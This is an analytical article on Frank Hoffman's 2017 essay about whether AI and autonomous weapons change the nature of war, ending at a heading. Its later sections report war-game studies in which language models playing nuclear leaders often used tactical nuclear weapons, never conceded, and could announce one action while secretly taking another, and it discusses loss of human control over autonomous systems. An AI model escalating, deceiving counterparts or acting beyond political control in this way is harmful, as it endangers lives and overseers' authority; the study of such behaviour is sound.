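# Frank Hoffman's 2017 essay on whether artificial intelligence will change the nature of war

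## The essay and the terms it uses

*Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (2017) is an essay by the American defence analyst Frank G. Hoffman on how artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons will affect war. The thirteen-page essay appeared in the Winter 2017–18 issue of *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College. Hoffman had served as a Marine infantry officer and retired from the Marine Corps Reserve in 2001 as a lieutenant colonel. Over a forty-year career as a national security analyst, he worked at Marine Corps headquarters, in the Department of the Navy and in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. When he wrote the essay, he was a research fellow at National Defense University in Washington. He was best known for his work on hybrid warfare, in which one opponent combines regular troops, irregular fighters, terrorism and crime in a single campaign.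 He was sceptical about new military technology, and published his opening remarks to a November 2018 conference at West Point as *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War* (2019).

Hoffman's question comes from the study of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose unfinished *On War* (1832) still supplies Western soldiers with much of their theory. Officers trained in that tradition learn that technology changes how people fight but not what war is. Hoffman asked whether machines that choose their own actions might be an exception. His two conclusions are in tension. He wrote that autonomy "will change the nature of war in several ways", above all by weakening political direction, but also that war will remain politically directed violence, full of accident and error. Antulio J. Echevarria II, the Clausewitz scholar who edited the issue, reported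 only the second, more reassuring conclusion in his note at the front of *Parameters Winter 2017* (2017), writing that for Hoffman war's essence "will not fundamentally change".

### Seven military revolutions

Hoffman uses "seventh" in his title because he added two military revolutions to the five identified by the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray. In a 2001 book, Knox and Murray used "military revolution" for an upheaval in politics and society that nobody controls or foresees. It remakes the state as well as its armed forces, and changes how much military power a state can raise and project. Each revolution builds on the ones before. As John F. Morris explains in the Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*, Knox and Murray used a separate term, "revolution in military affairs", for a cluster of new tactics, technology, doctrine or organisation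 that stays within the military sphere.

| | Revolution | What it brought | Who lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Westphalian state system | Taxes and banks that could pay for wars, and professional armies | Knox and Murray |
| 2 | The French Revolution | National mobilisation and large conscript armies | Knox and Murray |
| 3 | The Industrial Revolution | Mass production and standardised equipment | Knox and Murray |
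| 4 | The world wars | Combined arms, armoured attack, aircraft carriers, bombers and jets | Knox and Murray, for the First World War only |
| 5 | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear warheads and intercontinental missiles | Knox and Murray |
| 6 | Information | Instant global communication, imagery, and extremists who raise followers online | Hoffman, who finds a hint of it in Knox and Murray |
| 7 | Autonomy | Autonomous weapons, robot swarms, self-organising defences and machine learning | Hoffman |

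The exact number of revolutions is not very important. Murray, in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, a paper for a 2021 conference, still counted five, but his fifth was science, information technology and communications since the end of the Second World War, and he did not list nuclear weapons separately. On his list, autonomy might be the sixth revolution or just the latest part of the fifth.

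The definition is more of a problem. If nobody can foresee a military revolution, it is odd to announce one in advance. Hoffman's entry for the seventh revolution also lists only military equipment and software, which by Knox and Murray's definitions would make it a revolution in military affairs rather than a military revolution. His claim to a full military revolution depends far less on that technology than on his argument elsewhere in the essay that autonomy will loosen the ties between a public, its army and its government.

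Why did he think it was close? After a generation of halting progress, he wrote, the breakthroughs of the previous five years had brought the age of autonomy much nearer than people had expected. The decisive step was to join machine learning, in which software improves by finding patterns in large amounts of data, to unmanned vehicles. His showpiece was the board game Go. In March 2016 a program from Google DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol. Most experts had thought such a win fifteen to twenty years away, according to Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study that Hoffman used, and one of the program's moves so unsettled Lee that he left the room for fifteen minutes. A newer version started from the rules alone and worked out its own strategies in three days of simulated games. (Hoffman has this version crushing human masters. DeepMind in fact tested it against the program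 that had beaten Lee, and it won all hundred games.)

Rivals were also interested in AI. The Chinese military was moving from "informationalized" warfare, built on networks, to "intelligentized" warfare, built on AI, and Vladimir Putin had said in September 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. Hoffman thought calling this a Sputnik moment was only a slight exaggeration. Yet his conclusion puts "deep-learning AI" at least a decade away, although the Go programs already used deep learning. That estimate makes sense only if he meant mature military use.

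### What counts as autonomous

Hoffman takes his definition of an autonomous system from the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the board says such a system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" in pursuit of its goals, using what it knows about its surroundings, its own state and the circumstances it faces. In the preceding sentence, which Hoffman does not quote, the board classifies a system whose rules permit no deviation as automated rather than autonomous. The board also concedes that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense.

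This is a demanding test, and Hoffman's own first example fails it. He cites a German homing torpedo of the Second World War as the first autonomous weapon, relying on Ilachinski, who had qualified the claim with "colloquially speaking". According to an American analysis, *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a U-boat fired the torpedo on an ordinary collision course under gyroscope control. When it came near enough to a loud source, such as a ship's propellers, it turned towards the noise and kept turning until it hit. The Germans first used it in September 1943, and by the end of that year Allied escorts were towing noisemakers some 200 yards astern to draw it away. A common type was a pair of steel bars that clattered together in the water. The torpedo had one response to one signal, and steered for the bars as readily as for a ship. It could not compose courses of action or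 choose among them, so it was automated rather than autonomous.

A Patriot battery, the US Army's long-range air defence missile system, is harder to classify, as is a warship with Aegis, the Navy's combined radar and missile system. Software tracks incoming objects, sorts them and ranks the threats. In automatic mode it also fires, while an operator watches and can step in. Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) counted at least thirty countries that had defences with such a mode, which exists because some attacks leave a person no time to respond. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) places Patriot among "automatic" or "semi-automatic" air defences. The battery selects targets and when to fire, but it does so by rules that engineers and officers fixed beforehand, so it is closer to automation on the board's test.

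The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, gives a different result. In the wording Watts gave the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, the directive covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which describes a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

Some drones pick their own targets. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, searching for air defence sites, and attacks what it finds. A person points a homing missile at its target, and the missile has only a short flight in which to reach it. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* takes this contrast from Paul Scharre. In a more recent case, on 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone headed for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian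 investigators believe they can prove that AI chose the final target, Tu.no reported in *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times. They found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

If the investigators are right, that drone meets the directive's definition. The board's definition is stricter, because it also requires the system to compose a course of action. The drone selects a target when it picks an object that matches the description its programmers gave the software. To compose a course of action, it would have to work out an approach, hold off when a bus pulls in, or give up and search elsewhere.

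The definition Hoffman chose measures how sophisticated a machine is, not how dangerous it is or whether anyone can stop it. Scharre and Horowitz treat these as separate properties. A land mine and a toaster are equally simple, and both run without human control once set, but only the land mine kills. Weapons that are merely automated can go badly wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control* is a study of air defence systems whose cases include the Patriot missiles that hit friendly aircraft and Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that an Aegis cruiser shot down in 1988. A fast automated system, as well as an autonomous one, could cause the loss of political control that Hoffman goes on to worry about.

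### Nature, character and the trinity

Hoffman uses "the nature of war" to mean the features that define war. War is violent, it sets opposing wills against each other, and politics drives it. The character of war is how people fight in a given time and place, and it changes with technology, law, ethics and culture.

Gunpowder artillery is an example of a change in war's character. Murray writes that in the fourteenth century the French would have needed a siege of many months to retake each English-held castle. With fifteenth-century cannon they needed a few days, and they drove the English out of the country in little more than a decade. The war was still a violent contest between two crowns over who should rule.

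There is no agreed historical case of a change in war's nature, so the example has to be imagined. Suppose two states hand retaliation over to software, communications fail, and the machines keep striking after both governments have tried to stop. The argument is about whether to call this violence war when no policy directs it.

To look for changes of this sort Hoffman used Clausewitz's trinity, the three forces that interact in every war.

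Passion is the irrational element of Clausewitz's trinity. He described it as "primordial violence, hatred, and enmity" and called it a blind natural force. It makes a population willing to bear losses, and it can also lead people to demand revenge that their government does not want.

Chance covers probability and accident, such as a message that arrives late or fog that hides a column. Clausewitz associated the commander's talent with chance because judgement matters most where outcomes are uncertain. Part of that talent is *coup d'oeil*, his term for quickly grasping the truth of a situation. Chance is also a source of friction, his word for the errors, fear, fatigue and uncertainty that make real war differ from war on paper.

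Political direction is the rational force. Governments go to war for a purpose, and reason should govern the means they use and when they stop.

Clausewitz compared a sound theory of war to an object hanging between three magnets. Hoffman uses that image to argue against the many writers who draw the trinity as a triangle, because a triangle suggests a fixed relationship between the three forces.

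Clausewitz also tied each force to a group. Passion mainly concerns the people, chance the commander and the army, and policy the government. The match is only approximate, since soldiers also hate and cabinets can be irrational, and Hoffman treats the groups as secondary. Replacing soldiers with robots would therefore remove part of the trinity only if it consisted of people, army and government. If it consists of passion, chance and policy, chance remains because sensors still fail and two opposing programs can still interact in ways that neither side's engineers foresaw.

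Emile Simpson, whose article on Clausewitz appears just before Hoffman's in the Winter 2017 issue of *Parameters*, objects to the whole vocabulary. He argues that by "nature" Clausewitz meant war in the abstract, a duel that pure logic would drive to extremes, rather than war's permanent features. On this reading, the trinity sorts the reasons why real wars fall short of those extremes, and Clausewitz never identified it with the nature of war. This weakens Hoffman's claim to be applying Clausewitz's own test, but it also makes Hoffman's conclusion less shocking, because Clausewitz expected the relation among the three forces to vary from war to war.

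### The dispute Hoffman entered

Remarks by Robert Work at a conference in May 2017 prompted Hoffman's essay. Work, who was deputy secretary of defense until that July and the Pentagon's leading advocate of AI, said he had "sinned". Everyone agreed that AI would change how armed forces wage war, he said, but he had begun to believe that "it is also going to change the nature of war". Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017) gives his reasons. Fear is part of the nature of war, and Work asked how it plays out when most of the action is between unmanned systems. He also expected uncertainty to change, because learning machines would give *coup d'oeil* to more and more commanders. He still held this view four years later, when he told Axios in *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) that AI would remove some of war's uncertainty.

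Hoffman hedged more than the headline suggests. He said in 2017 that surprise would be "endemic" because nobody would know how good an enemy's AI was until they fought it, and because many AI systems working across one network might interact in ways no one had yet seen. He also ruled out weapons that choose their own targets. A weapon might carry a list of five targets in order of priority, and if it could not find the fifth, it would dive into the sea or destroy itself.

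Most Clausewitz scholars thought Work was wrong. Murray, whom Hoffman quotes, held that no amount of computing power can anticipate how an enemy will adapt. Air University's *Techno-Fetishism and Meta-Rhetoric* defends the orthodox view differently, arguing that the trinity is permanent because human nature is constant and each part of the trinity has a human element. This assumes that people will go on supplying the human element at every point, which Work had questioned. Murray's argument is stronger because it needs only an opponent who adapts, and software can adapt. But it answers Work on uncertainty, where he had already conceded a good deal, and does not answer his question about fear.

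The two sides defined the nature of war differently. Work summed it up as a collision of will, fear, uncertainty and chance, with no mention of politics. Murray defines it by friction, chance and uncertainty, and calls it immutable. Hoffman's short definition includes violence, opposing wills and politics. A machine that feels no fear changes the nature of war by Work's definition but not by Murray's.

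Hoffman called Work's side "modern-day heretics" but did not fully side with them. He asked whether the orthodox were too strict in requiring one of war's elements to disappear altogether before they would accept that war's nature had changed. He borrowed from Echevarria the idea that a shift in the elements' relative weight might be enough.

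## Whether a change of degree is a change in war's nature

Hoffman does not number the steps of his argument, but there are four:

1. War's nature consists of passion, chance and political direction acting on one another.
2. The weight of each force varies from war to war.
3. How people fight, including the weapons they use, alters those weights.
4. New weapons can therefore change war's nature by degree, even though none of the three forces disappears.

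The argument is valid, and the dispute is over its first premise. A critic who defines war's nature as the set of forces, not the balance among them, can accept that weapons shift the balance and still say that war's nature has not changed.

### Echevarria, the magnets and the chameleon

Hoffman found the middle steps in *Globalization and the Nature of War* (2003), a monograph by Echevarria, who later edited his essay. Echevarria attributes to Clausewitz the idea that war has two natures. The objective nature is what all wars share, such as violence, friction and chance. The subjective nature is what makes each war unique, such as its armies, doctrines and weapons. The two constantly interact. A new weapon can make war more or less violent or uncertain, though it will "probably never eliminate" either quality. The objective nature also affects the subjective, as when the Cold War rivals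 signed treaties to keep a conflict from becoming nuclear.

Hoffman quotes the passage on weapons but does not mention the result of Echevarria's own test. Echevarria applied the trinity to the war against al-Qaeda and found all three forces gaining strength. Leaders could direct operations in real time and stir up hostility faster and over a wider area, and the flood of information might well add to uncertainty. Although he accepted that the weights of all three forces had shifted, he concluded that war "remains essentially Clausewitzian in nature".

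Clausewitz places theory between the magnets to warn theorists against explaining war by one force alone. Hoffman takes the magnets to show the three forces attracting and repelling one another, but the image doesn't show the forces altering each other, so it supports him less than he thinks. He has better evidence a few lines earlier in *On War*, where Clausewitz calls the three forces "variable in their relationship to one another".

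In the standard English translation of Clausewitz, by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, war is more than a chameleon that "slightly adapts its characteristics to the given case". But the German word translated as "characteristics" is *Natur*, and in a more literal version war "alters its nature somewhat in each particular case". Hoffman credits that version to Werner Hahlweg, who edited the German text. The English wording appears in Echevarria's monograph. Echevarria explains that a chameleon changes colour while its organs stay the same, whereas war can change the proportions of its internal forces. An article from AUSA, the Association of the United States Army, puts more stress on permanence, treating the three elements as fixed and only their substance and relationship as variable.

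The literal translation helps Hoffman against anyone who cites Clausewitz to argue that war's nature never changes. It also creates a difficulty for him, because if war's nature changes in each particular case, it changed in the Crimean War and the Falklands War too, and AI is only the latest of many causes.

### The case for a fixed essence

The strategist Colin Gray, whom Hoffman quotes as a proponent of continuity, held the opposing view. In *How Has War Changed Since the End of the Cold War?*, Gray (2005) wrote, "If war's nature were to alter, it would become something else." He thought war's nature was the same in the twenty-first century as in the fifth century BC.

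Gray called this a "logical and empirical point", but it rests almost entirely on logic. If "nature" means whatever makes an event a war, every war must have it, and no discovery about robots could disprove the claim. Hoffman cannot easily object, because he too defines war's nature as the things that set war apart from everything else. Gray also had a practical worry that does not depend on definitions. The Pentagon was then rebuilding its forces around information technology, and he thought loose talk of war's nature changing encouraged people to expect dramatic results that would never come.

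Murray's argument, based on how enemies adapt, is more empirical, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks technology will abolish chance. Hoffman does not think it will, and his argument requires only that chance can matter more in one war than in another. Murray's argument does not refute that.

Echevarria challenged the view that war's essence is fixed. In *Dueling Natures*, Echevarria (2008) argues that the neat split between war's nature and its character was a compromise that ended a 1990s quarrel in which the armed services had interests at stake. Airpower enthusiasts held that information technology would lift the fog of war and so change its essence. If they were right, the United States could do without large reserves. Advocates of land and sea power answered that war's nature never changes and that reserves were still a sensible precaution. Both sides could accept a formula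 in which only war's character changed.

Echevarria thinks the formula fails because, if war's nature never changed, all wars would follow one pattern, and if one escalated they would all escalate. This goes too far, since games of chess differ even though the rules stay the same. His own position is the more modest one that hostility, chance and purpose occur in every war in varying degrees. He concedes that the resulting doctrine, that "war has an unchanging nature that is itself changeable", is "unhappily awkward", but says he prefers the awkwardness to a faith in technology.

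### How large the change must be

Once both sides agree that the forces persist and vary in strength, only the choice of standard remains. The military historian Hew Strachan uses a strict one. In *War and Technology* (2026), he treats killing and wounding as indispensable to war and says that people who call a bloodless contest a war are using a metaphor. By that standard, a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid and hurts nobody would not count as war, even a new kind.

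No war could meet this standard, because a change that altered war's nature would make it something other than war. The standard still allows for radical changes in how states fight. Strachan thinks three things might prove revolutionary: the use of tactical nuclear weapons, software that coordinates attacks from land, sea, air and space, and general AI, which would match or outdo people across most mental tasks. He expects all three to make combat more violent, provided that people are still doing the fighting.

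The loosest standard treats any shift in the relative weights of war's elements as a change in its nature. By that standard, the war against al-Qaeda changed war's nature, as did nearly every other war, so Hoffman's main claim is true but unremarkable.

*War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* (Echevarria, 2017), published a few months before Hoffman's essay, offers a usable standard in between. Hoffman does not cite it. Echevarria points out that Clausewitz himself believed war's nature had changed in his lifetime. In 1812 Clausewitz drafted a statement explaining why he and several fellow officers had resigned their commissions rather than serve with Napoleon's army. Before the French Revolution, he wrote, rulers fought much as duellists settle an affront, cautiously and for small stakes, and most of their subjects had little part in it. The Revolution brought popular hostility into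 the ranks. With such armies, Napoleon could try to destroy his opponents' forces instead of outmanoeuvring them, and aim at conquest instead of a better bargain.

Echevarria concludes that usually only war's character varies, but "every now and then its entire nature changes". In the Napoleonic case, a surge in popular passion transformed the other two forces by changing the risks a commander could take and the aims a government could pursue. Prussia's leaders did not recognize this in 1806, and their army suffered a humiliating defeat.

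Echevarria says that Clausewitz was too dismissive of earlier wars, and he cites Frederick the Great's own account of the Seven Years' War, which put the dead at some 853,000. Even if Clausewitz's history is wrong, this is the best of the three standards. It rules out ordinary wars but still allows for a change in war's nature, and it explains why a general should care about the answer.

By that measure, AI would have to change what governments can fight for or whether they can stop fighting. Faster targeting would not be enough. Hoffman predicts effects on all three forces, but some of these effects oppose each other. For example, using machines avoids fatigue but introduces breakdowns. He offers no way to add the effects up, so although he shows that AI will disturb the balance, he does not show that the disturbance will be of the Napoleonic kind.

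### Hoffman's two conclusions and his condition

Hoffman gives two answers in his closing pages. He writes that "violence, human factors, and chance" will certainly remain, and that politically directed violence will be war's most enduring aspect. In the next paragraph, he writes that "the nature and character of war will be changed".

The argument from degree removes most of the contradiction, because war's elements stay the same while their proportions change. But Hoffman had earlier equated war's nature with its essence, and he now says that its nature changes while its essence endures. He needed separate words for the elements and their proportions.

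Political direction poses a harder problem. It is the force Hoffman most expects autonomy to weaken, but it is also part of what he says will endure longest. Both can be true if direction weakens without vanishing. He asks whether machine-speed decisions would leave it delegated, weakened or "entirely eliminated". In his summary he settles on "could weaken", but he never argues against the possibility that it would be eliminated.

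Hoffman argues that war will remain an instrument of policy as long as people are responsible for directing it, writing the code, and fielding and maintaining the machines. AI models now write code too, so if read literally, part of this condition is already failing.

Who writes a weapon's software does not settle who directs the war. If a defence ministry has an AI model write a drone's navigation software, tests the result, and decides when the drone flies, it has given up no political control. Yet human programmers may have written every line of retaliation software that their own government can no longer stop. Maintenance does not settle who directs the war either, since a crew can refuel and launch a drone that it cannot recall. The important part of the condition is responsibility for directing war, which requires someone with authority to know roughly what the software will do and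 to be able to halt it. Machine-written code threatens that only indirectly, if it leaves armed forces with programs that nobody on their side understands.

The condition is also too weak, because any human can satisfy it. In March 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, a private company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability. People made the decisions throughout, but war is an instrument of policy only if the people in control answer to the government fighting it.

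### Cases at the limit

Others have tried to say where a change of degree would become a change in war's nature. In February 2018, soon after Hoffman's essay appeared, US defense secretary Jim Mattis told reporters that he was questioning his long-held premise that war's fundamental nature does not change, but did not yet have the answers. According to defense reporter Aaron Mehta, Mattis said that if war ever ran "completely on automatic pilot" with people as spectators, it would no longer serve a political purpose.

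This would meet even Strachan's kind of standard, because an element would be gone. But automation alone would not remove that element. A government could still set a war's aim and then watch, just as someone still chooses the destination of a ship on autopilot. Political aims often change during a war, however, as Echevarria's monograph notes, and a government that could only watch could not change the machines' aims to match. Mattis's case therefore depends more on whether anyone can still redirect the machines than on how much they do.

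In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Alloui-Cros (2022) argues that it does not. He treats AI as a tool that continues a very old effort to strike faster and from further away, and points out that landmines already work without human intervention. He expects AI to improve commanders' planning much as the chess program AlphaZero improved grandmasters' play, by showing them ideas they had not considered. With the machine handling the calculation, people can concentrate on politics, psychology and ethics.

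His answer, like Hoffman's, holds only "as long as humans remain in control" and are free to reject what the machine proposes. He is confident that they will remain so mainly because he believes that ethics and the will to resist cannot be computed. Even if that is right, it shows only that people ought to keep making the decisions, and they could still hand them over to machines. He also says AI systems do as they are told and will therefore be easy for an enemy to predict, which is hard to reconcile with his admiration for AlphaZero's ability to find strategies that nobody had taught it.

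Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, accepts this verdict for existing systems and asks about a machine that is both superintelligent and conscious. Clausewitz had dismissed the idea of "war by algebra", in which the two sides compare their strength on paper instead of fighting, because he thought human passion ruled it out. Compagnoni suggests that two perfectly rational machine commanders might manage it by calculating who would win and each destroying its own forces accordingly. He thinks one or two elements of the trinity could collapse, perhaps leaving only passion, in the form of a machine's constant fear for its own survival.

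Compagnoni grants that perfect knowledge is impossible, so chance would shrink but not disappear, and it might shrink very little against an equally clever opponent. On policy, he worries most about a superintelligence that is *not* conscious. Each side would have to prepare for an enemy that never pauses, and governments would lose influence once the fighting began. He describes policy's role as "diminished", which takes Hoffman's claim about a change of degree further.

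De Roucy-Rochegonde, who directs the technology centre at the French institute Ifri, argues that if AI changes human beings, it changes war, because Clausewitz thought of war as an act of human will. In her account, officers who approve a machine's proposals under time pressure, without knowing how it reached them, lose the habit of judging, and their will is reduced to going along with what the system suggests. She accepts that the war in Ukraine would look familiar to a soldier from the Somme, and that people wrongly predicted that the machine gun, the aeroplane or the atomic bomb would end war as they knew it.

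This is a serious objection to any condition based only on whether humans are still in charge, because humans could keep all their formal powers without exercising any. She cites research on how people's abilities decline when they leave memory, navigation or calculation to machines, and reports of very brief human checks on Israel's targets. This evidence makes a loss of judgement plausible, but it does not establish that soldiers' wills have changed. She suggests that war may be undergoing its first true metamorphosis, but the French Revolution had already changed the people who fought, and Clausewitz thought it changed war's nature for that reason.

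### Hoffman's later versions

Hoffman returned to the question in *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (*Orbis*, 2019). In the abstract he writes, more carefully than in the earlier essay, that war's nature is "largely enduring, but it is not immutable". He says its elements are always present, and social and technological change alters them. He also argues that AI brings a new source of rational calculation into war, which decades from now "may well deserve recognition as a new element".

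Adding an element to Clausewitz's trinity would be a different kind of change from shifting the weights of the existing ones. There is some reason to add machine calculation, because the trinity's rational force is the subordination of war to a government's purpose, and a machine can calculate superbly without serving any government's purpose. But no war before the computer had this element, so adding it would mean that war's nature was no longer what all wars have in common. That would be a much bigger break with Clausewitz than anything in the 2017 essay.

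In his latest revision, *The Pentagonian Test*, Hoffman (2026) argues that Clausewitz left out the material side of war. He proposes adding technology and economics, which have always been part of war, as two "magnets" alongside the original three, but he does not add one for machine reason. Clausewitz even treated weapons as inessential to fighting, using wrestling as his example. Hoffman attributes the omission to Clausewitz having lived before large-scale industry, when military technology changed little.

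Every war has needed tools and resources, so adding them to the theory corrects it but does not show that war has changed. The addition does affect the argument from degree. Hoffman's 2017 essay treated technology as part of war's character, able to affect war's nature only by shifting the balance among passion, chance and policy. If technology is one of the elements of war's nature, a new weapon changes that nature directly. This makes Hoffman's original claim much easier to prove, but the claim then applies to fifteenth-century cannon as well as to AI.

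## Political control and public support

Hoffman argues that autonomy will weaken political direction because fast attacks leave leaders no time to decide, and wars that kill few of their own soldiers give them less reason to hesitate. He also expects public passion to change as propaganda improves and citizens lose touch with the people who fight for them.

### Speed and delegation

Hoffman reasons that cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles will give leaders so little time to respond that they will have to settle in advance who may fire, and when. He quotes General James Cartwright's forecast that decision cycles would shrink from minutes to microseconds. The retired general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain had just given the name "hyperwar" to fighting at such speeds, with machines making nearly all the decisions. (Hoffman's explanation of hyperwar includes vehicles that move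 faster than light, which is impossible. He presumably meant sound, but the slip is in his 2019 version too.)

Hoffman asks whether hyperwar would change the nature of war, or just its conduct, if it weakened both political direction and human guidance, but he does not answer.

How much political control leaders keep depends on what they delegate. A president who authorises warships to shoot down incoming missiles automatically has made a political decision early and can withdraw it later. A software error can have terrible results, but the order does not commit the country to a war. An order to strike back automatically at another country's territory does, because software would then determine whether the two countries were at war, perhaps on the basis of a false warning. Hoffman blurs this difference in his summary table, which lists defensive systems as displacing human decisions "to initiate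 warfare".

Hoffman wrote in 2019 that governments should not be expected to hand strategic questions, such as whether to go to war or accept battle, to an algorithm. He gave no reason, but governments' public commitments on nuclear weapons support him so far. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use.

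Governments also have a reason to break such a promise. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because leaders have less control. A government that badly wants to deter an attack might therefore give up some control on purpose. A government could also keep the formal decision to go to war but find that its automated defences and the enemy's had already started one.

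### US rules on human judgement

The main American rule is still the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every shot. The quoted phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement into law and add some specifics. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing the weapon's target.

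The committee draft is not binding, and it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigns a testing office to check that the systems work, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The requirement to be able to stop a system is the most relevant to Hoffman's worry, but it would help little in an exchange that ended before an operator had understood what was on the screen.

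The administration was meanwhile pushing for faster adoption, and *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported a presidential order to do so in June. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's proposed twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up the proposal, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command does not repeal the directive, but until someone defines "appropriate", a commander under pressure to use autonomous weapons has a lot of room to decide what it means.

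### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that led Hegseth to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk was partly about this gap. The Pentagon had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons.

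Todd Blanche, speaking for the Justice Department, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation. The America First Policy Institute, which backs the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that supplies a critical system and then reserves control over lawful military uses of it (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

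Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It said the Pentagon was punishing it for its views and had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The courts have split over Hegseth's designation of Anthropic, which he made under two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about models that might fail during operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United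 States Department of War*. In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic set political direction against human judgement, though Hoffman had expected the two to go together. The Pentagon defended an elected government's authority over its own forces, but it also wanted to remain free to use software that might decide whom to kill. Anthropic tried to protect human judgement through a contract that voters had no say in. Congress could resolve the conflict by deciding which autonomous weapons are lawful, but a court ruling on supply-chain law will not resolve it.

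### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In 2019 Hoffman worried that civilian leaders might come to prefer the calculations of an "algorithm assistant" to the advice of their officers, a concern missing from the 2017 essay. This possibility makes it important to know what such an assistant would recommend.

Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one,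 and only that model was told it was an accident.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The often-repeated 95% figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures, not the share in which anyone used a weapon.

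The finding closest to Hoffman's concern is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often when it faced a deadline. In games without a deadline, it used them 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a model that looks cautious in a test without a deadline may be reckless in a crisis, when a leader would have the least time to question it.

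A larger experiment had less alarming results. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of those answers were threats.

The two results are closer than they look. Jensen's team asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's games averaged nearly sixteen turns. If a model had a 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, it would choose one at least once in about 80% of fifteen-turn games. Payne's models also faced an opponent that retaliated, and were assigned the role of a leader with something to lose.

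The more troubling result in the larger study is that when Jensen's team asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose nuclear options when the country they were advising was North Korea. That may be sound strategy or a stereotype, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which. Neither experiment shows what a president would do with the advice. Political direction would suffer if leaders treated the answer from one run of a model as a considered judgement, without knowing that a second run might have produced the opposite answer.

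### Wars that cost fewer lives

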